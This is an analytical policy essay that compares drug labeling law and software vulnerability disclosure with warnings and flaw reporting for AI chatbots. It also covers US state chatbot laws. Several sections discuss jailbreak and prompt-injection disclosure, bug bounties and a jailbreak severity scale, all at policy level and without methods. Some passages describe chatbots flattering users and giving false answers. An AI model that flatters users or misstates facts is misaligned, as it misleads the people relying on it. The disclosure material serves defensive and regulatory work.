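Once a drug is on the market, its maker must report any serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of learning of it, and must investigate promptly. The maker reports most other side effects quarterly or yearly. These reports can reveal a new danger but not how common it is, because many patients and doctors never report side effects and nobody counts the patients who took the drug without harm.

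A drug company that finds a new danger can warn about it before the FDA approves the warning. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* lets the company add or strengthen a warning as soon as it sends the FDA the new text, though the FDA may reject the change later. The FDA's 2008 revision of the rule limited such changes to those based on newly acquired information, with enough evidence that the drug causes the harm. The company needs approval before it weakens a warning or makes almost any change to Highlights, the part of the label that busy doctors are most likely to read.

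The rule makes warnings easier to add than to remove. Lawsuits also give drug companies a reason to add warnings rather than remove them, since patients sue over missing warnings much more often than over excessive ones.

### Who could have changed the label

A company sued for failure to warn can argue that federal law prevented it from giving a better warning. If it couldn't have obeyed both federal and state law, federal law prevails and the suit fails. In three cases, the Supreme Court considered whether the company could have changed the label.

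The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant tried to inject Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, directly into a vein, but the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Wyeth had warned on the label that injection into an artery could cause gangrene, but not about the particular danger of injecting the drug directly instead of using a drip, which would have removed almost all the risk.

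Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved its wording. The Court replied that the maker is responsible for its label "at all times" and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning itself. At least 20 earlier patients had lost limbs, and Wyeth had known of the first case since 1967. The FDA monitored 11,000 drugs with limited resources and could not order a label change until 2007. Levine kept the jury's $7.4 million award, less a reduction for an earlier settlement.

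Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic versions of Reglan, a stomach drug, for several years. Studies had found this disorder in up to 29% of patients who took the drug that long. By law, a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name original, so its maker can't strengthen the warning on its own. The manufacturers could have asked the FDA to help strengthen the label, but the justices ruled 5–4 that this wasn't enough to let the women's suits against them continue.

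Both women's doctors had prescribed Reglan by name. Their pharmacists substituted the generic, as state law allowed, so the women lost the right to sue that Levine had. The majority conceded that from the women's point of view the result "makes little sense". Generics made up 75% of prescriptions dispensed in 2009. In 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their labels while it reviewed the change, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

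A travel company that builds its chatbot on another firm's model is in a better position than a generic drug maker, because it can write its own warning. If a law made it repeat the developer's warning word for word, its customers might have nobody to sue when the warning proved too weak.

*Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2019, involved more than 500 people who had suffered unusual thigh fractures while taking Merck's Fosamax, a drug for weak bones. In 2008, Merck asked the FDA for permission to add a warning about "stress fractures" to the label. The FDA rejected that wording because it might not describe the fractures that doctors were reporting. The agency invited Merck to try again, but Merck withdrew the application. The label carried a proper warning only in 2011, when the FDA ordered one.

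The Court held that an FDA refusal protects a company only if the company had fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA had then told the company it would not approve the warning. A judge rather than a jury decides whether this happened. The justices sent the Fosamax case back to the lower court to apply the test.

This rule gives drug makers a reason to be candid that AI companies mostly lack. A drug maker that hides evidence from the regulator can't later cite the regulator's decision in its defense. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI relied on its own general notices without first having to show anyone what it knew about ChatGPT's errors.

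The cases also show that the system can be slow. Merck's scientists discussed the risk of unhealed bone damage internally around 1990, although the evidence was then only theoretical. Reglan's makers mentioned the movement disorder on the label in 1985, but the FDA did not order a boxed warning until 2009. The regulator made the warnings specific, but patients waited years for them, and lawsuits helped uncover the problems.

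### The doctor between the maker and the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, drug makers generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient. The rule makes sense because a doctor can check a long technical label against a patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, and because the patient can't get the drug without a prescription.

The rule also lets a maker meet its duty to warn even if the patient never hears the warning. MDedge's *Boxed warnings* points out that there is no reliable way to ensure that even doctors know about boxed warnings, which they typically don't see in print. The FDA therefore requires pharmacists to give patients a plain-language leaflet with some drugs. Some courts have also made exceptions to the rule. In 1985, the highest court in Massachusetts required makers of contraceptive pills to warn women directly, partly because women often chose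 the pill themselves with little involvement from doctors.

A system card, like a drug's prescribing information, is written for an expert, but most chatbot users have no expert to read it for them. The closest equivalent to a doctor is a business that chooses a model and sets it up for others. A hospital, for example, can test a model on its own cases, block it from answering questions about doses and train its staff. Parents can control a teenager's account, but they are unlikely to know much about prompt injection. The chatbot itself could display a warning when a user's question calls for one, but it may be wrong about its own reliability.

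None of these can do everything a doctor does. A hospital may know the patients, but it can't stop them from opening ChatGPT at home. Where an intermediary does exist, the AI company may use it as a defense. In *Webb v. Special Electric*, a 2016 asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn users by warning a knowledgeable buyer, if it reasonably relies on that buyer to warn others. An AI company could argue that giving a travel company a system card is enough. That argument would be weak if the AI company knew that its business customers seldom passed such warnings on.

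### Risk statements in advertisements

American drug companies may also advertise prescription drugs to the public. A television advertisement must state the drug's main risks, and since 1997 the FDA has let companies provide the rest on a website, in a magazine or by phone. These advertisements often list side effects rapidly over pleasant scenes, such as picnics. In 2023, the FDA issued a rule requiring companies to present the main risks in plain language, in speech and text at the same time, without distracting sounds or pictures.

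On September 9, 2025, President Trump ordered a crackdown on misleading drug advertisements. The FDA announced that it would send thousands of warning letters and about 100 orders to stop particular advertisements. It also said it would begin writing a rule to end the 1997 allowance, so that companies would have to put much more safety information in the advertisement itself. A longer list of side effects isn't necessarily more useful, because viewers may not remember it, but it would make each advertisement more expensive, and some companies might stop advertising on television.

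A company that promotes a drug's benefits to patients has to mention the drawbacks in the same place, and that principle is more relevant to AI than the list of drawbacks itself. New Jersey's highest court went further in 1999 and held that a drug maker that advertises to patients can't rely entirely on their doctors to warn them. In its suit against OpenAI, Florida makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT's advertisements. Under a drug-style rule, an OpenAI advertisement for ChatGPT's medical answers would have to mention that they can be false, so potential customers would see the warning before they got into the habit of asking.

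### The antidepressant warning

In October 2004, the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and teenagers. The agency had combined the results of 24 trials involving more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking the drugs had such thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. Doctors feared that the warning would put young people off a treatment that prevented more harm than it caused.

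Lu and colleagues examined this in a 2014 BMJ study, using records from 11 American health plans that covered about 2.5 million people aged 10 to 29 and 5 million older adults. They projected the pre-warning trends forward and compared them with what happened in the second year after the warnings.

| Age group | Antidepressant prescriptions filled | Poisonings by psychiatric drugs | Deaths by suicide |
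|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | Down 31% | Up 22% | No detectable change |
| 18 to 29 | Down 24% | Up 34% | No detectable change |
| 30 to 64 | Down 15% | No clear change | No detectable change |

There were about 77 extra poisonings among the 2.5 million young people. Lu and colleagues treated poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts because the health plans did not reliably record whether people had harmed themselves on purpose.

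In a letter to the BMJ, Barber, Miller and Azrael argued that the poisoning code was a poor measure of suicide attempts, since it misses most of them and includes some accidents. Other national data showed no matching rise in self-harm among young people. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the warnings, so other changes at the time could have affected the results. Because newspapers covered the danger heavily, the effect of the boxed warning cannot be separated from that of the coverage.

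The evidence that prescriptions fell is much more convincing than the evidence that suicide attempts rose. A 2024 review in Health Affairs, which Lu co-wrote, concluded that the warnings had done more harm than good, but it is still partly subject to the same problems of timing and publicity.

The bottom row of the table may matter most for chatbots. The 2004 warning was about children and teenagers, yet prescriptions also fell among people aged 30 to 64. Nobody has tested whether users react to chatbot warnings in the same way, but if they do, a notice that a chatbot is often wrong about children's medicines might lead adults to distrust its sound advice about their own medicines.

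### The hormone therapy warning

On November 10, 2025, HHS, the federal health department, announced that the FDA would remove most of the boxed warning from hormone drugs for menopause. The FDA had added the warning in 2003, after a study of more than 26,000 women linked two types of hormone pill to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. The warning covered all estrogen drugs, including vaginal creams that deliver much lower doses than the pills in the study.

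The president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists described spending half an hour explaining the treatment to a patient, who would then see the warning at the pharmacy and "just get scared" (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). A later analysis of the study found that estrogen-based drugs were associated with an increased risk of heart problems for women in their 70s, but not for women in their 50s. The single warning was too strong for the younger women, who are the most likely to want the drugs.

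The box probably deterred some women, but it can't explain the whole fall in use, because prescriptions had already plummeted after the study's first results came out in 2002. HHS blames the box for the fall and also claims hormone therapy may cut heart disease by as much as half. JoAnn Manson, a Harvard researcher whose work helped lead to the original warning, supported removing the box but told Perrone that the evidence for such broad benefits isn't that conclusive.

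The FDA's method was also open to criticism. Marty Makary, who then led the agency, had praised hormone therapy in a book before taking office. He invited a dozen experts rather than convening one of the FDA's standing advisory committees. The experts overwhelmingly favored the drugs, and many prescribed them or advised their makers. An outside regulator can therefore have its own bias toward a product, and a company's warning may change when the government does.

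The FDA moved the warnings about heart disease and breast cancer to a less prominent part of the drugs' labels, and kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on products that contain only estrogen. Consultant360 reports that the American Society of Clinical Oncology, a cancer doctors' group, still advises people who have had breast cancer not to take hormones that circulate through the body.

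The FDA approved the first six revised labels after 29 companies submitted changes. Demand for hormone patches has since grown enough to cause shortages, *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action* (Miller, 2026) reports. By October 2026, makers were producing twice as many patches as a year earlier, according to *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (EconoTimes, 2026). The timing suggests that removing a warning can increase sales, but officials were also publicly praising the drugs throughout, which may have had as much effect as the label change. *Why testosterone therapy warning labels may soon change* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the government is now seeking milder warnings for testosterone too.

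### A drug-style label for medical answers

The next table contains an invented draft of the label a company might write if it had to label its chatbot's medical answers like a drug. It compares each field with what AI companies publish in system cards and similar reports.

| Field | Draft entry | Can today's reports fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | "Explaining medical terms and preparing for an appointment" | Partly. The company can name a use, but a drug maker would have to show that patients benefit. |
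| Boxed warning | "May fail to recognize an emergency. For chest pain, call 911 first." | Partly. A test can reveal the failure, but not how often it injures people. |
| Contraindications | "Do not use to read X-rays or other scans." | Partly. Test scores can show weakness, but not that the risk always outweighs the benefit. |
| Warnings and precautions | "May agree with a mistaken self-diagnosis, especially in a long conversation." | Partly. Companies can test for flattery, but short tests don't cover weeks of use. |
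| Adverse reactions | "Major false claim: ___ in 100 medical answers" | No. OpenAI's 4.8% covers everyday answers on all subjects, from a 2025 model. |
| Particular groups | "Children, pregnant women, people in crisis: ___" | Partly. OpenAI has published results for difficult conversations about suicide, but they are not injury rates. |
| Recent changes | "New model since November 12. Retested on drug interactions." | Yes. The company knows the date, the version and which tests it ran. |
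| Reporting | "Report a harmful answer to the company or the regulator." | Half. The company can give its own address, but the label also needs a regulator that investigates. |

The company could fill the biggest gap itself by having doctors check a random sample of real medical conversations, with names removed. OpenAI has already measured false claims in everyday traffic. If the doctors found major errors in 40 of 2,000 answers, the company could publish a rate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points. It could also publish rates for children's medicines or pregnancy, but each would need its own sample.

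Finding out how many people were harmed is much harder. The harm depends on what the user does with a false answer, and the company rarely learns whether they believed it, asked a pharmacist or took the pill. Bean and colleagues showed that testing the model alone isn't enough to find out. To fill in the label properly, the company would need to run trials with real users and track what happened to them. A drug maker runs trials before sale and keeps collecting reports afterwards.

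The timetable would also need to change, because an AI company may replace its model before a months-long review ends. The drug rule for urgent warnings would suit chatbots better, since the company could post a new warning at once and the regulator could check it later. Each warning could expire unless a fresh test still found the fault, to avoid another warning that outlasts the evidence by decades. Someone other than the company would have to run that test, because the company could end an unwelcome warning by choosing easier questions.

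## Software: disclaimers for users, deadlines for flaws

Drug makers agree on their warnings with a regulator, but software companies have mostly had no such regulator. Over several decades, they developed two opposite habits. They tell ordinary users in the license that they promise nothing, but when an outsider finds a security flaw, they usually fix it within weeks and publish a notice describing it. So far AI companies have handled false answers with disclaimers, and attacks on agents with fixes and published notices.

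### The "as is" license

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, goods sold by a merchant come with an implied warranty of merchantability. This is a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and it applies even if the seller never states it. Section 2-316 lets the seller withdraw the promise. The version in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* requires a written disclaimer to mention merchantability by name and be conspicuous. Selling the goods "as is" generally removes the warranty too. Courts have usually treated packaged software as goods, so software sellers could use these disclaimers.

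According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, the drafters required conspicuous wording to protect buyers from surprise. This is why so many disclaimers, including Anthropic's, are in capital letters. But buyers see the capitals only if they open the document. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license. Most of those left too soon to read much of it.

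A license can protect a software seller even when the seller knew about a bug. In 1993 a building contractor called Mortenson used a program made by Timberline to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million lower than Mortenson intended. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some customers who had run into it. The license limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software, and in 2000 Washington's Supreme Court enforced that limit, so Timberline could tell only the customers who complained and leave the others to bear the cost.

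The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act stops sellers who give a written warranty from disclaiming all implied warranties. But it covers only tangible consumer goods, according to Terms.Law's *The Legal Limits of Disclaiming Warranties* (2025), so it probably doesn't apply to an online chatbot. Even if an AI company gave a written warranty, few customers would notice, because it would be in a document they don't open. Warranties are therefore unlikely to set good sellers apart as Grossman hoped.

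### How a security flaw becomes public

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read somebody's files. The usual way of handling one is called coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker or to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix. Everyone involved keeps quiet in the meantime, which is known as an embargo.
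3. The maker releases the fix, and the maker, the finder or the coordinator publishes a notice.
4. The flaw gets a public identifier, such as CVE-2016-7613, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. CERT/CC's guide also shows the record passing to a national database.
5. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder or coordinator publishes anyway.

The deadline came out of a long dispute. Software companies wanted researchers to stay silent until a fix was ready, and researchers complained that their silence let companies do nothing. In the 1990s, many researchers simply posted flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, with exceptions for cases such as flaws that attackers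 are already using.

Google's security team, Project Zero, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Google's researchers had previously let companies set the timetable for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team disclosed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when those companies missed the deadline. After these disclosures caused controversy, it added a 14-day grace period for fixes that were nearly ready, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). If attackers are already using a flaw, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows only seven days.

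Google competes with both companies, so this is another case of a company exposing a competitor's faults. But Project Zero also reports flaws in Google's own products and announces its rule in advance, so its disclosures are harder to dismiss as attacks on competitors.

### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

The best-known evidence comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that publishing a flaw made its maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of fixing a secret flaw each day. It would fix half of such flaws in about ten weeks. At 2.5% a day, it would take about four weeks. (The daily rates are invented.)

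The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the raw data released by Arora and colleagues and found that published flaws stayed unfixed for longer than private ones. This may be because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fix those first. The researchers adjusted for severity, so their finding that publishing flaws speeds up fixes depends on how well they did it.

Project Zero's own record is also encouraging. From February 2015 to July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws that had been fixed or had passed their deadline. Companies fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Google published the other 60, or 3%, without a fix. One company responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. These are Google's figures about its own policy, and it acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead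 of other people's. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from companies taking longer to fix flaws that had no deadline.

Publishing flaws also gives attackers information. Google argues that its reports on unfixed flaws help attackers little, because each usually describes only one part of a working attack. People who haven't installed a fix are the most exposed. Willis (2025) points out that a flaw isn't really fixed until they install it, and attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Google therefore waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the details.

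AI is making that wait more dangerous. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. Other people found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a fix, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Some open-source developers have stopped relying on embargoes. Ruano Rincón (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes one of them, Willy Tarreau, who now releases fixes immediately and leaves unneeded details out of their descriptions.

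### Flaws without a complete fix

Users don't have to update a chatbot like ChatGPT, because OpenAI changes it on its own servers and everyone gets the new version. This isn't true of models that people download and run themselves, which the maker can't recall. In other ways, the procedure for software flaws fits AI less well.

A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and test the result, but an AI company that blocks a known jailbreak can't be sure that a different one won't work. CNAS (2026), a think tank, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defenses without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. They did find narrower ones, and the next month Britain's AI Security Institute developed a more powerful method of attack. Hallucinations are even harder to fix because there is no single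 fault to remove, so the company can only make them rarer.

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. With ordinary software, a coordinator can tell every affected company at once. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. If a researcher tells only OpenAI about a jailbreak that also works on Gemini, Google may not hear of it.

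Severity is also hard to grade. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks is modeled on the standard score for software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Graders score a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which graders may raise but not lower.

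The same jailbreak can get a different score on Anthropic's severity scale depending on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 because no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale also covers only help with cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

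Companies keep a flaw secret until they fix it because the details help attackers. That reason applies to some AI failures but not others.

| | Ordinary security flaw | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company fix it completely? | Usually | Not so far | Seldom | No, but it can make it rarer |
| Would details help attackers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
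| What can a warned user do? | Install the update | Limit what the agent can reach | Very little | Check the risky answers |

Suppose a researcher finds that an airline's chatbot misstates refund deadlines in one answer out of eight. Publishing this would help passengers immediately and give attackers almost nothing, so the researcher has little reason to wait 90 days. A disclosure deadline could still be useful if it required a warning rather than a fix. The researcher might give the airline two weeks to check the finding, then publish it unless the airline had put a specific warning beside the text box. The threat of publication already gets software companies to repair flaws, and it could get the airline to warn passengers before the repair is finished.

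### Reporting an AI flaw in 2026

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company. The follow-up, *FLARE-AI*, examines 12 reporting systems and finds them hard to use together. Only three allow anonymous reports. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Many researchers didn't know which channels existed.

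Longpre and colleagues then built a single form with only six required fields. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already done harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess as evidence. They can then download the report or send it to several companies, databases and coordinators at once. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also has no equivalent of the 45-day rule, so a company that receives a report can still ignore it.

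Companies' reward schemes, known as bug bounties, show which failures they are willing to treat as software flaws. OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety scheme on March 25 that covers prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, describes a scheme that pays up to $30,000 and covers prompt injections that steal data or make an agent take harmful actions. Google's scheme doesn't cover hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google (2023) had already excluded them, along with jailbreaks in a user's own session.

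OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public scheme and runs occasional private contests instead. The main channels for reporting one differ a good deal:

| Channel | Who can take part | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contest on biological dangers, April to June 2026 | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 | No, a secrecy agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic's scheme on biological dangers | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
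| Anthropic's scheme on cyberattacks, for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |

The figures for the two paid schemes come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the restrictions in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, and attribute the more open scheme to outside pressure, since Anthropic set it up after the June dispute over Fable.

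The secrecy agreements remove the last step of the software procedure, the public notice. They may also prevent someone who reports a jailbreak to one company from telling another company whose models it also works on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, tell every affected company at once and publish each company's response time. Both have a stake in this, since Gleave runs an organization that tests models for AI companies, and Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

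Google objects that a bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's content, according to SecurityWeek, and asks people to report them inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track what happened to the report. Google also argues that such problems need long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google's argument is stronger for hallucinations, because a billion users could report false answers every day and paying for each one would teach the company little. It could instead pay for evidence of patterns, such as a chatbot regularly getting one country's tax deadlines wrong.

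### Labels that companies write for themselves

Software companies have also tried short labels for ordinary users. Since December 2020, each app in Apple's App Store has had to show what personal data it collects, in a format that Apple compares to the nutrition label on food. The label avoids some of the license's faults because it appears where people choose the app and uses the same categories for every app, but the app's own developer fills it in.

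Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, checked the labels by examining the code of 1,759 apps and recording where they sent data. About a fifth of the apps were labeled as collecting no data. Of those, 80% contained tracking software, and 69% contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened. Contacting such a server doesn't prove that an app collected data in Apple's sense, so some of these labels may have been correct. Developers can also mislabel apps by mistake, because they often use other companies' components without knowing everything those components do.

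The labels were still somewhat informative, since apps whose labels disclosed data collection contacted trackers more often, 92% of the time. But a user who chose an app because its label listed no data collection would usually have been misled.

A similar label for chatbots could more easily mislead. An outsider can watch where an app sends data, but a company could truthfully report a low hallucination rate by choosing easy questions. A common label would require an outside tester to ask every chatbot the same questions.

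### Two changes in European law

The European Union is now limiting both of the software industry's habits. Since September 11, 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report any flaw that attackers are actively using (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. This applies to products already on sale. Most of the act's other duties, including a policy for handling outsiders' reports, start on December 11, 2027 (HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* gives December 10).

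The act also requires the company to tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. American software law generally has no such duty to give a specific warning. But the duty covers only security flaws that attackers are exploiting. If criminals were hijacking an AI agent through hidden instructions, its maker might have to warn users under the act. A false answer about a medicine wouldn't trigger the duty, even if it misled many people. The act also generally excludes services that people use only through a website, so it might cover a chatbot's phone app but not the same chatbot in a browser.

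The other change weakens the "as is" clause. The EU's new product liability directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms and, according to the directive's preamble, can't avoid it just by listing every conceivable side effect.

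An injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. Once the person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that kept a bad test result from users could therefore have to produce it in court. The directive takes effect through national laws, so people's rights will also depend on each country passing its law on time.

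The directive still doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the $1,000 tax mistake. False answers that cause injury are a harder question, because the preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product". An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Someone hurt by a chatbot's advice would have to persuade a court that the fault lay in the software that produced the answer, not just in the answer.

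## Laws that now require warnings from chatbots

American legislators introduced about 126 bills on chatbots in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By the end of July, 16 states had passed one, JCOTS reports. Many of these laws make companies tell users something, but seldom anything about how a chatbot goes wrong. A legislature can require three quite different messages:

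- AI notice: "You are talking to an AI."
- Error warning: "This answer may be wrong."
- Harm warning: "Using this chatbot may harm you."

Telling users that a chatbot is an AI does not warn them about any failure mode. Users who know they are talking to a machine can still believe its false answer about a refund or come to depend on it for companionship.

### The twelve state laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compares state laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Most also protect minors, and several bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. The paper lists no general duty to tell users that answers may be false.

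In the table, "companions" means chatbots that seem human and can keep up a relationship over many conversations.

| State | Chatbots covered | Extra duties for minors | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Companions | No, but a separate law adds them in 2027 | Since 2025 |
| California | Companions | Yes | Since January 2026 |
| Hawaii | Companions, with no exception for business uses | Yes | Since 2026 |
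| Oregon, Washington | Companions | Yes | 2027 |
| Georgia | Companions | Yes, including some age estimates | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Companions | No | 2027 |
| Colorado | Any chatbot that simulates human conversation | Yes, including age estimates | 2027 |
| Connecticut | Any chatbot that simulates human conversation | Yes, including a ban where certain harmful interactions are foreseeable | 2027 |
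| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any chatbot that simulates human conversation | Yes | 2027 |

JCOTS sees no point in separating companion chatbots from other chatbots, because the risks come from the underlying model and the design, whatever the company calls the product. By that reasoning, the five states with the broader definition chose the better one.

The states also differ in when a company must give the notice and what happens if it doesn't. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires only that the company state that the user "is not communicating with a human". Washington requires the most frequent reminders for minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

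| | New York (2025 law) | California (SB 243) | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the AI notice | Every user | Anyone using a chatbot that a reasonable person would mistake for a human, and every known minor | Every user |
| When | At the start, but no more than once a day, then every three hours | Every three hours for known minors, with no set time for adults | At the start, then every three hours, or every hour for minors |
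| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | $1,000 per violation or the actual damages, whichever is greater | Actual damages |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Injured users | Consumers and the state |

Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports the New York penalty. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that Washington enforces its law through the state's general consumer protection act.

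### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to warn users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but not to explain which minors or why. A mother who reads the notice won't learn from it about flattery, or about how long emotional conversations can change a chatbot's behavior, so she won't know to look for these problems in her son's chatbot.

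The crisis referral requirement applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The company then has to direct that user to a service such as a suicide hotline. Unlike a permanent notice, the referral reaches the users who need it when they need it, though it isn't a warning about the chatbot.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made, and the state will publish data from the reports. A high count could mean that a chatbot attracts people in distress or that its maker is good at detecting them, and the count won't measure how often the chatbot made things worse.

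SB 243 also differs from the 1965 cigarette act in a way that favors users. Its duties are "cumulative", meaning they add to a company's other legal duties. A company that posts the required notices can still face a claim under other law for not giving a better warning.

### New York's ban on flattering minors

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on October 28, 2026. Starting January 1, 2027, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, claim to have human emotions or encourage secrecy. It also may not use personal details that the minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

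The law takes the fourth position, requiring companies to fix the product instead of warning the user. A company can't comply by telling a 15-year-old that its chatbot tends to flatter, because the flattery is the violation. The law also affects adults, since a company must check that users are adults before giving them the features banned for minors, and generally can't rely on their word. Its definition is wide enough to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, but exempts chatbots that can only do narrow jobs such as customer service.

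However, the law doesn't define flattery. Brinsa cites two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be encouraging the child or breaking the law. And if a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks about a candy bar the next day, the law might bar the chatbot from taking the allergy into account.

A single bad answer might also be enough for a violation. Suppose a chatbot gives New York's minors a million answers a day and flatters in one out of every 10,000 (both numbers are invented). That would be 100 possible violations a day, with penalties of up to $2.5 million if a court counted each answer separately. A company that measured its flattery rate would be counting its own violations, so it has a strong reason not to measure it. Brinsa contrasts this with SB 1119, a newer California law that requires "reasonable measures",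 risk assessments and independent audits. A company under that law has more reason to test, because the tests help show that it complied.

### The error warning that New York vetoed

New York also came close to requiring an error warning. In 2024, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers. Two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, introduced a bill requiring every generative AI system to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". The legislature passed it almost unanimously, but Governor Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

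Lawmakers had already weakened the bill. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) explains that the original version also covered "inappropriate" output and set a $25,000 penalty. The final version set the penalty at $1,000 for each user who didn't get the notice.

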